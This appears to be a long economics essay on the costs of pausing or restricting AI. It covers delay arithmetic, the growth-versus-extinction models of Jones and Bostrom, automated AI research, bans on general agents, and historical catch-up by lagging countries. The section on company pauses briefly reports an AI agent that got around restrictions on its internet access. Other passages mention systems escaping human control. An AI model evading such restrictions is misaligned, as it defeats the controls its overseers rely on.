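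We can't learn much from these data about which path the economy is on, because small effects are to be expected now on a modest path and also at the start of a steep one. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, so AI had a part in only 1.4 percent of all work. By their formula, that would have raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, too little to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations. All three scenarios are almost identical at this stage, and nearly all of their divergence comes after 2027.

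### What restraint would cost

If Acemoglu is right, a country that used no AI for ten years would give up between 1 and 2 percent of its GDP, less than a year of ordinary growth. In the three scenarios, a country without AI would be 1.6, 7.7 or 24 percent poorer in 2030 than it could have been. Even the 24 percent loss would barely affect workers as a group, because in that extreme scenario nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. But wages with AI are 11.5 percent lower than without it in cognitive occupations such as accounting, and 34 percent higher in other occupations such as electrical work, so forgoing AI would help the first group and hurt the second.

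But even if AI raises growth only slightly, some kinds of restraint would still greatly reduce productivity. In Jones and Tonetti's account, even 2 percent growth depends on machines continually taking over new tasks. If AI is how that process continues, a country that refuses it might not keep growing at 2 percent, so 2 percent growth would be the wrong baseline to compare with the accelerated path. A permanent freeze on new automation would eventually eliminate most of the country's productivity growth. The loss would build up gradually, because machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. By Jones and Tonetti's formulas, productivity would be only a few percent lower after the first ten years of a freeze.

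Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and hasten its dangers. Large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks, but a single broken link can do enormous damage. If so, the early years of advanced AI would offer the least output in return for the risk, and a country that held back from automating then would lose less than one that held back later.

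## The case that a temporary delay is recoverable and worth its price

A country can expect very fast growth from AI and still choose to delay it, if it thinks the danger avoided outweighs the cost of waiting. That cost is easier to calculate than the danger.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a delay moves a country's whole growth path back by one year. Its income in any later year is then what it would otherwise have been the year before. If growth is $g$, the delay lowers income by

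$$1-\frac{1}{1+g}=\frac{g}{1+g}$$

For a delay of $D$ years, the loss is $1-(1+g)^{-D}$.

| Yearly growth | Income lost after a 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 9% | 22% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| 18% | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| 30% | 23% | 41% | 73% |

The losses in the table are slightly too high for a country that keeps growing at 2 percent a year while it waits. If its growth then rose to 18 percent a year, a one-year delay would cost it 14 percent of its later income, rather than the 15 percent in the table.

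The loss shrinks again when growth slows, because a country that is one year behind lacks only the latest year's growth. Suppose AI raises annual growth from 2 to 18 percent for 20 years, and growth then returns to 2 percent. In each of those 20 years, a country that starts the boom a year late is 14 percent poorer than it would have been without the delay. In year 21 it has its last year of fast growth, and the loss disappears.

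Discounted at 4 percent a year, the lost output in this example totals about 13 times what the country produced in the year before the boom, but only 1.8 percent of the discounted value of all its future output. Nearly four fifths of the loss falls in the second decade, when even the country that waited is more than five times as rich as it was at the start. How much the loss matters therefore depends on how much people value extra income once they are already rich.

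### Waiting together and waiting alone

If a country delays together with its rivals, it doesn't fall behind them as it would by waiting alone. In the example, waiting alone for one year leaves its rivals 16 percent richer than it for 20 years, and waiting alone for two years leaves them 34 percent richer.

A country that waits alone also gains less safety than one that waits with others. A government can avoid some dangers by itself, such as sudden unemployment or the failure of an automated power grid. But a system that escapes human control, or that helps somebody design a virus, endangers countries that had no part in building it. A small country that waits alone hardly lowers that risk, though a leading developer can lower it more, at least until others catch up.

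Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares three ways of pausing. In the first, a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but current leads are a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer, though an exemption for national security might push the work into military programmes. An international ban with good verification could prevent that. But some states would cheat if enforcement were weak, and tight enforcement might make the ban permanent by leaving nowhere for development to continue. Bostrom also considers a more limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

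### What a country might not recover

Later growth cannot bring back people who die while medical advances are delayed. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. AI could not have prevented all of them, and new treatments would still need clinical trials. But if AI eventually halved the death rate, each year of joint delay would mean roughly 31 million additional deaths. A country that delayed alone could probably import many of the new treatments, so it might lose far fewer lives. Joint delay protects a country's relative position but can lead to more deaths, because it postpones the treatments everywhere.

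Industry might not come back either. During a five-year ban, companies may build chip plants and data centres in other countries, and the best engineers may move there to work on them. The country with the ban would also have to accept technical standards and safety rules written by the countries that went ahead, and perhaps their claims to the resources in space that Davidson discusses. Countries that delayed together would largely avoid these losses, provided no important country stayed out.

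The case for a temporary delay assumes that the delay ends. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban. He compares a government that keeps postponing to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". At every point, the people in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but a single dominant power or a world body with wide discretion over timing would face little of it.

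### Progress during the pause

A pause on training new AI systems need not stop firms from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. If computing hardware keeps halving in price every 2.5 years, it will cost a quarter as much after a five-year pause, so a country could run far more AI for the same money. It could also skip approaches that had failed elsewhere. Both effects should shorten the recovery.

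Cheap computing would do less for physical industry. Binder estimates that chips and robots are a small part of the cost of an automated economy, so cheaper computing would not speed up the construction of power stations. A government that wanted a quick recovery would have to keep building power stations during the pause.

Bostrom considers the same stock of unused chips and methods a danger, because AI might advance explosively when the pause ends, before people have had a chance to get used to weaker systems. The features of a pause that limit lost output can therefore also make it less safe. Governments could bring the stored computing power into use gradually, but output would then recover more slowly.

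### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Let $g$ be the growth, $\delta$ the yearly risk, and $v(c)$ the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, $c$. Another year of AI is worth it as long as

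$$\delta\, v(c)\le g$$

Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is roughly 6. The expected loss from a year of AI is then 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. But as people get richer, an extra dollar means less and staying alive is worth more dollars, so $v$ rises. They should stop using AI when $v$ reaches 10.

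How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter $\gamma$. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half its previous level if $\gamma$ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. With logarithmic utility, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, even though the total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent. If $\gamma$ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start, and it is best not to use the AI at all. Jones invented both yearly risk figures for illustration, so the useful result is how much the answer changes with them.

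In his second model, people choose between adopting AI now, which carries a one-time risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Value of extra consumption | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
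| Falls slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extinction risk, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. Longer life isn't subject to this limit. Jones describes deaths from disease and deaths from extinction as being in the same units, so a technology that sharply reduces deaths from disease can justify a considerable risk of extinction.

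A government that delays the AI by a year can still adopt it next year. Jones's equations can also be used to estimate the welfare lost by waiting. If $\gamma$ is 2, postponing 10 percent growth by one year reduces welfare by the same amount as a 0.2 percent risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the figure is 0.7 percent. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the two figures rise to about 0.6 and 1.1 percent. So a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, and under most of these assumptions a smaller reduction would be enough. The 1.8 percent in the earlier example is higher mainly because it was calculated as if a dollar were equally valuable to rich and poor.

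These thresholds are low enough to strongly support a short joint delay if safety researchers use the time well, but they give little support to a delay in which nobody learns anything. They also apply to humanity as a whole. A country that waited alone would bear its share of the cost while removing only part of the risk.

Jones mentions that waiting for the risk to fall may be best but does not calculate how long to wait. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to calculate this. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and the corrected results show that pausing is optimal in some cases.

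In this model, rich countries have more reason to wait than poor ones because their citizens gain less from extra consumption. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people consider extinction much worse, and they would accept less risk than the levels in his table.

### Slow adoption as a way of learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study dangers that people discover over time. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. If the new one turns out to be harmful, some industries that have switched will be unable to go back. For example, a school system might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

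The longer the new technology goes without a disaster, the safer it looks. Suppose people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that it will cause a disaster, and that if it does, the disaster will arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year. After 10 years without one, their estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after 20 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to begin with the industries where failure would do the least damage and to spread the technology faster as the evidence improves.

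Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay removes little of the total, as in the example where a year's wait removed 1.8 percent of all future output. Other things equal, if people discount the future at 5 percent a year, raising the new technology's growth rate from 3 to 4 percent halves the amount by which an industry's potential damage can exceed its output before adoption becomes too risky.

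The result does not carry over directly to explosive growth. The model requires people to discount the future at a higher rate than the new technology grows, so if it grew at 18 percent, the discount rate would have to be above 18 percent. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. That is nearly true for a country that waits while others go ahead, because it can watch what happens to them, but if every country waits, there may be much less to learn from.

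### Bostrom on people now alive

Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people alive today. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it cured ageing and kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone, $x$, satisfied

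$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

or $x$ below 97 percent. This compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safety to improve, the best delay is usually much longer than nothing and much shorter than forever. The table gives Bostrom's results without discounting.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
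| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves, and the wait can be short if safety improves very fast. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life then count for less.

The assumption of 1,400 years matters more than any other. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent, and the best delay under Bostrom's formula would rise from eight months to nearly 11 years. A reader who doubts that AI will soon cure ageing can therefore accept his reasoning and still favour a long delay.

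He also considers when a pause does the most good. He assumes that safety improves quickly for about a year once a finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it in their own safety work. With a 20 percent initial risk, pausing for four to 16 months at that stage is best in seven of his eight scenarios. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jones's point about weak links favors pausing earlier, when less output would be lost. But a pause that sacrifices little output is still not worthwhile if it comes before researchers have anything to test.

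Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critical commenter on the LessWrong version expects people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, even though the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems.

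Concern for future generations would favour waiting longer, but not indefinitely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that some other catastrophe destroys civilization first. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the yearly risk of another catastrophe. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, each year of waiting must make AI safer by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could still be rational.

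### What advocates of delay ask for

Most public proposals are for delays of years, not generations. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for "an extra year or two". At 18 percent annual growth, a delay of that length would lower later income by 15 to 28 percent for as long as the fast growth lasted. He had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, which went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

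Kokotajlo and his coauthor Larsen propose an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would cost less than a ten-year standstill. If growth rose steadily from 2 to 18 percent over ten years instead of one, later income would be roughly half what it would otherwise have been, the same loss as from a delay of about four and a half years.

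In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents expect it to, and object only to much faster progress. Such a policy might sacrifice none of the growth that most economists forecast. It would sacrifice a lot of growth only if progress would otherwise have been extraordinarily fast. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share a minimum safety standard, and that governments will make international coordination a top priority.

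### The company pauses of 2026

Some companies have already paused work for short periods. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI suspended further training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. These decisions show that developers can halt selected work at short notice, without waiting for a treaty, when they see a specific danger.

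Short pauses by AI companies are almost useless for estimating what a delay would cost a country. Even if OpenAI's two-week pause had set the whole US economy back by two weeks, later income would be lower by less than 0.1 percent at 2 percent growth and by only 0.6 percent at 18 percent growth. The smaller loss would be undetectable in national statistics. The companies also kept selling their existing models, and customers could buy from competitors. A national ban on using advanced AI would prevent both, and it would have to last far longer than a few weeks to have a visible effect on growth.

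## How much of the growth needs automated research and general agents

A ban could be limited to two kinds of AI that cause particular concern: systems that do AI research themselves, and general agents that carry out long projects with little supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. A country that banned only these two kinds would lose little growth if most of it came from other kinds of AI, but much more if growth depended on them.

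### Research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the review of explosive growth discussed earlier, and Matthew Barnett expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, even after it can do research. Their *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) disputes the view, often expressed by leaders of AI companies, that scientific research will be AI's greatest contribution.

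US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Government statisticians credit private research with 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much, which brings the total to 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. Extra capital per worker accounts for around half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI system that could do any job would usually earn more outside research.

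The figure of one fifth probably understates what research contributes, because better technology also gives firms a reason to buy more machines. If capital earns a third of income, each point of productivity growth eventually adds another half point through investment. Including this raises research's contribution to 0.6 points, or nearly a third. Most growth still comes from elsewhere, but Erdil and Barnett themselves think that automating all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. One year of that extra growth would exceed what Acemoglu expects from AI over ten years.

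They also argue that research jobs need much the same abilities as other jobs. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, operating equipment or directing long studies. They conclude that AI will already have taken over many ordinary jobs by the time it can take over a whole research job.

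Critics reply that AI research could be an exception. It needs no wet laboratory, and few rules require a person to do it. If the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are very well paid. Reliability also matters less in research than in surgery, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. Finally, AI companies understand this work better than any other and own the records needed to train systems to do it.

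Events since 2025 favour the critics on timing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by its models and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Good decisions are only part of a research project, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But even if machines take over AI research early, most of the growth may not come from it. That depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one.

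### When improvements feed on themselves

Erdil and Barnett give even odds that AI could keep accelerating its own software research if that research needed only researchers' effort. But it also needs computing power for experiments. If effort and experiments substitute for each other only as well as labour and capital do in US manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, the acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient.

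*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole network of research fields instead of software alone. The model has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, better AI speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

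Let $M_{ij}$ be the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in technology $j$ increases yearly progress in technology $i$. The condition for explosive growth is

$$\rho(M)>1$$

where $\rho(M)$, the dominant eigenvalue of the table of these numbers, measures the strength of all the loops together. Suppose there are two fields, and a 1 percent improvement in either increases its own progress by 0.7 percent and the other's by 0.4 percent. Neither could keep accelerating alone. But if both technologies improve by 1 percent, progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so progress outpaces the technologies themselves and their growth rates rise. If each field gave the other a boost of only 0.2 percent, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

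Using a simple model based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues simulate full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors. Within six years, the equations reach a singularity, the point at which they give infinite values. As in the two-field example, a modest contribution from outside software can matter a great deal when the loops are close to the threshold.

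The result depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find, how much progress in one field helps the others, and how much of the extra output goes back into research. It also depends on whether recent AI trends are a good guide to a world where machines do the research. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over further tasks fast enough. So 5 percent automation outside software might not be enough if people kept doing the remaining tasks.

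### Why automating research may do little

Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone has an ambiguous effect. The numbers that Korinek and colleagues use in their scenarios for 2030 help explain why. In their model, permanently doubling research effort raises the stock of ideas by only about 27 percent in the long run. If output doubles and the research budget doubles with it, ideas and output eventually rise by another 27 percent. The extra output pays for research that adds a further 9 percent, then 3 percent, with the gains shrinking toward zero.

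AI barely speeds up the discovery of ideas in these scenarios. By 2030, the stock of ideas is 0.07 percent larger than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 0.20 percent larger in the substantial one and 0.61 percent larger in the extreme one. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually raise the stock by only about 10 percent, and most of that increase would take decades.

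Korinek and colleagues call these effects a likely lower bound. In their model, physical tasks still hold research back, and new ideas make people more productive but do not automate any work. The model also takes improvements in AI as given, so any gains from AI improving itself are included in the assumed productivity of AI, not in the stock of ideas. If those gains explain the difference between the extreme scenario and the modest one, a ban on automated AI research could cost far more than 0.61 percent.

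### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Returns to research appear to be higher in AI than in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling research effort would then eventually double efficiency, not raise it by 27 percent. They use this to work out how much each improvement in AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power:

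$$\text{return to research}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort rises as AI improves, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much AI improves as algorithms become more efficient. AI's ability is its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, which means raising it by at least 15 percent per point.

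The actual gain seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research output tends to rise less than people's speed at their own tasks, because research needs more than labour. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

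Small changes in the data could reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to between 7 and 8 percent, below the estimated gain. However, OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold would be higher.

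Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work, so their result is compatible with the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which describes what might happen after machines take over all software research.

An acceleration might also do little for the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as speeding up code or proving theorems, without getting much better at messier work. The acceleration could also stop when the easy improvements run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, making better use of the chip can at most double the program's speed.

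### Three designs of restraint

A country could ban automated AI research, ban general agents, or allow only narrow AI. The table compares how much of the growth would remain under each policy if the country also refused to import what it banned at home.

| Source of growth | No automated AI research | No general agents | Narrow AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and software built for one task | Remains | Remains | Remains |
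| General AI that helps people with their work | Remains, improves more slowly | Remains | Lost |
| AI that does whole jobs alone | Remains, probably arrives later | Mostly lost | Lost except for specialised jobs |
| AI that does AI research alone | Lost | Mostly lost | Lost except for specialised tasks |
| Full automation | Possible, probably later | Unlikely | Unlikely |

**No automated AI research.** Forgoing this would probably sacrifice the least growth if Erdil and Barnett are right, because agents could still take over ordinary work. The main loss would be time. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing power used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have added a threefold yearly gain. Computing power has therefore contributed nearly 60 percent of the combined growth. If algorithms stopped improving but computing power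 kept growing that fast, progress that would have taken five years would take about nine.

A ban on automated research should cause less delay than that, since people would keep improving algorithms. But this assumes that progress without the ban would follow recent trends. If automated research would have caused an explosive acceleration, the loss could be far larger. Even a four-year delay would nearly halve later income during a boom with 18 percent annual growth.

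A ban in one country might also do little to stop the loop elsewhere. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even if no organisation could do so alone. Companies under the ban could contribute to that process by publishing their methods, while forgoing the extra speed of automated research themselves.

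The equations in Korinek and colleagues distinguish tasks that AI does alone from tasks it does with a person, so they allow a rough estimate of the GDP gain without general agents. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work alone and raises GDP by 32 percent by 2030. If AI always worked with a person but saved as much on each task, the equations imply that GDP would still be about 20 percent higher than without AI. If the savings per task also fell to the level in the substantial scenario, the gain would be about 12 percent.

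Workers would do better under this restriction, at least at first. Total labour income would be roughly 11 to 19 percent higher than without AI, compared with 0.5 percent in the original scenario, because AI would help workers without replacing them. These estimates leave out unemployment, which would lower them slightly. They also assume that people would use AI on as much work as in the original scenario, which is doubtful if agents are what make AI convenient to use.

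A country that banned general agents could lose fairly little output in the first few years and still give up most of the eventual growth. If every task needs a person to direct the AI, the number of people still limits output, which rules out the self-reproducing capital behind most forecasts of growth above 30 percent. The loss looks especially large under Erdil and Barnett's argument, since they think ordinary jobs require the ability to act independently over long periods.

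None of the estimates above isolates the effect of narrow AI. Even the low estimates from Acemoglu's calculation and the scenarios for 2030 mostly concern general-purpose language models. Jones and Tonetti's projection for ordinary automation may be a closer guide, because past automation also relied on specialised machines. In that projection, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

Narrow tools could do more than that if they made human researchers much more productive. Under the relationship between effort and ideas that Korinek and colleagues use, permanently doubling effective research effort in every field would raise the stock of ideas by about 12 percent after ten years and 27 percent eventually. That would add about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth over the first decade, assuming no effort is wasted on duplicate work. Tools that only predict protein structures or search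 for new materials would raise overall effective research effort by much less.

Advocates of "tool AI" want powerful systems that help people with particular tasks but do not pursue broad goals of their own. Such tools could still bring medical advances that GDP undervalues. They could also support very fast growth if specialised machines could do all the construction, mining, repair and assembly needed to make more machines. But engineers would have to develop a system for each of these jobs, and the jobs often involve unexpected problems that more general systems would handle better.

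A narrow system may also be unsafe. A system built only to improve algorithms could speed up AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it might discover methods that give other systems broader abilities. A country that allowed only narrow AI would therefore also need to restrict its use for improving algorithms if it wanted to prevent AI from improving itself.

### What would settle the question

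AI companies already have much of the missing information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists visibility into automated AI research as its first priority. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Economists could use those figures to replace several of the guesses behind the 15 percent threshold.

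The most useful evidence would show how better AI changes what the same researchers achieve. A company could give randomly chosen teams access to a newer model and compare their results with those of teams using the old one. It could also vary each team's size and computing power. If extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power, automated researchers would soon face the same limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

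*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI that can do more kinds of research and AI that does the same research more cheaply. Counting AI workers would not be enough to estimate growth, because many AI systems with the ability of first-year students might never match one outstanding researcher. The paper connects both kinds of progress to observable growth rates, so the estimates could be updated as AI improves.

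Better data on AI research would not be enough to estimate how much a ban on general agents would reduce growth. Economists would also need to know how much firms save on the same task with a specialised tool, a general assistant that works with a person, or an agent that works alone, and how those savings relate to changes in firms' total output. The available data fall far short of this. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

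## How fast countries that lag have caught up

A delay does much less harm if a country can recover the lost ground afterwards. Most of the evidence on whether it can comes from the Great Divergence and the attempts to reverse it. Mali, as noted earlier, went from about a fifth of Britain's income per head in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth today, though both figures are rough. There is no direct estimate for Mali before 1950, so the 1800 figure is based on estimates for the rest of West Africa. Today's figure would be a forty-fifth or less at market exchange rates, which ignore how much cheaper many things are in Mali.

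Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, report a similar pattern worldwide. Average income in 17 "Western" countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The 17 include Japan, the most famous case of catching up, so the grouping partly reflects which countries later became rich.

### When technologies arrive and how much people use them

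Comin and Mestieri follow 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology in each country, they fit a curve to the growth in its use, adjusting for the size of the economy. If two countries' curves have the same shape but one starts later, the later country has a longer adoption lag, which they measure from the year of invention. If one curve stays lower after many years, that country uses the technology less intensively. For example, it has fewer telephones for its income or makes less of its steel in the new furnaces.

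The average adoption lag is 42 years, and the average country uses a technology 47 percent as intensively as the West does. In the table, early adopters are faster than 90 percent of the sample and late adopters are slower than 90 percent.

| Technology | Invented | Years between early and late adopters | Average intensity of use (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 113 | 83% |
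| Electricity | 1882 | 55 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 59 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 6 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

New technologies now reach poor countries within years of reaching rich ones, but the gap in how much people use them has widened. For each year later a technology was invented, its use outside the West is about half a percent lower relative to Western use. Relative use of an invention from 1950 is therefore about 40 percent lower than that of one from 1850.

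When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model, the income gap between the West and the rest widens 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual 3.9-fold. The late arrival of technology explains a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and weaker use of it explains the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use is weaker. They also assume every country's curve bends in the same way, and they discard about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. The two trends remain when they relax the main assumptions.

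A government can end the delay in AI's arrival almost immediately by lifting a ban on it. But if the country then used AI half as intensively as the leading countries, it would stay behind, and Latham-Proença's fixed lag would be too optimistic.

Mobile networks look like an exception, at least in how quickly they arrive. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the data to 31 technologies and finds that developing economies use third-generation mobile networks 98 percent as intensively as advanced economies, and fourth-generation networks 135 percent as intensively. These series count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so they are better evidence that networks now arrive quickly than that poor countries benefit as much from them.

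### Convergence since 1990

For most of the twentieth century, poor countries as a group did not catch up with rich ones. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) finds a trend toward convergence from 1990 and actual convergence from 2000. Since 2000, poor countries have closed about 0.8 percent of the income gap with rich countries each year, or 1.5 percent if sub-Saharan Africa is excluded. At those rates, halving the gap would take about 87 years, or 46 without sub-Saharan Africa.

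Growth at the frontier also slowed. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimates that close to a third of measured convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from richer economies falling back rather than poorer ones catching up.

China and India account for much of the catch-up. Paul and Sumner measure inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same average income and 1 when one country has all the income. Weighted by population, the coefficient fell from 0.68 in 1990 to 0.44 in 2015 and then levelled off. Without China and India, it rose from 0.55 in 1990 to more than 0.62 in 2024.

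Recent years have been worse. According to the World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook*, about half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with the richest countries since 2019. Fortune (2026), citing the same forecasts, reports that a quarter of developing economies will end 2026 poorer than they were before the pandemic. War, debt and energy prices explain much of this, so these setbacks are weak evidence about the effects of AI. But they leave many countries entering the AI transition with less money to invest in it.

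### Japan, China and the two Koreas

A few countries refused foreign technology or lost access to it, so they are closer parallels to a country that abstains from AI. The incomes below are Angus Maddison's historical estimates unless another source is given, and the older ones are approximate.

**Japan.** From the 1630s, the Tokugawa shoguns forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and confined European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and reformers took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. In 1870, Japan's income per head was about 23 percent of Britain's. The new government abolished the feudal domains, made schooling compulsory, hired foreign engineers and imported whole factories. It could build on widespread literacy and a well-developed internal market.

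The Meiji reforms transformed Japan within a generation, but its income per head grew by only about 1.5 percent a year until 1913, when it was still just 28 percent of Britain's. Britain was growing too, and the United States grew faster than Japan. Japan did not reach Britain's income per head until about 1980, after losing the Second World War and then growing by 8 percent a year for more than two decades.

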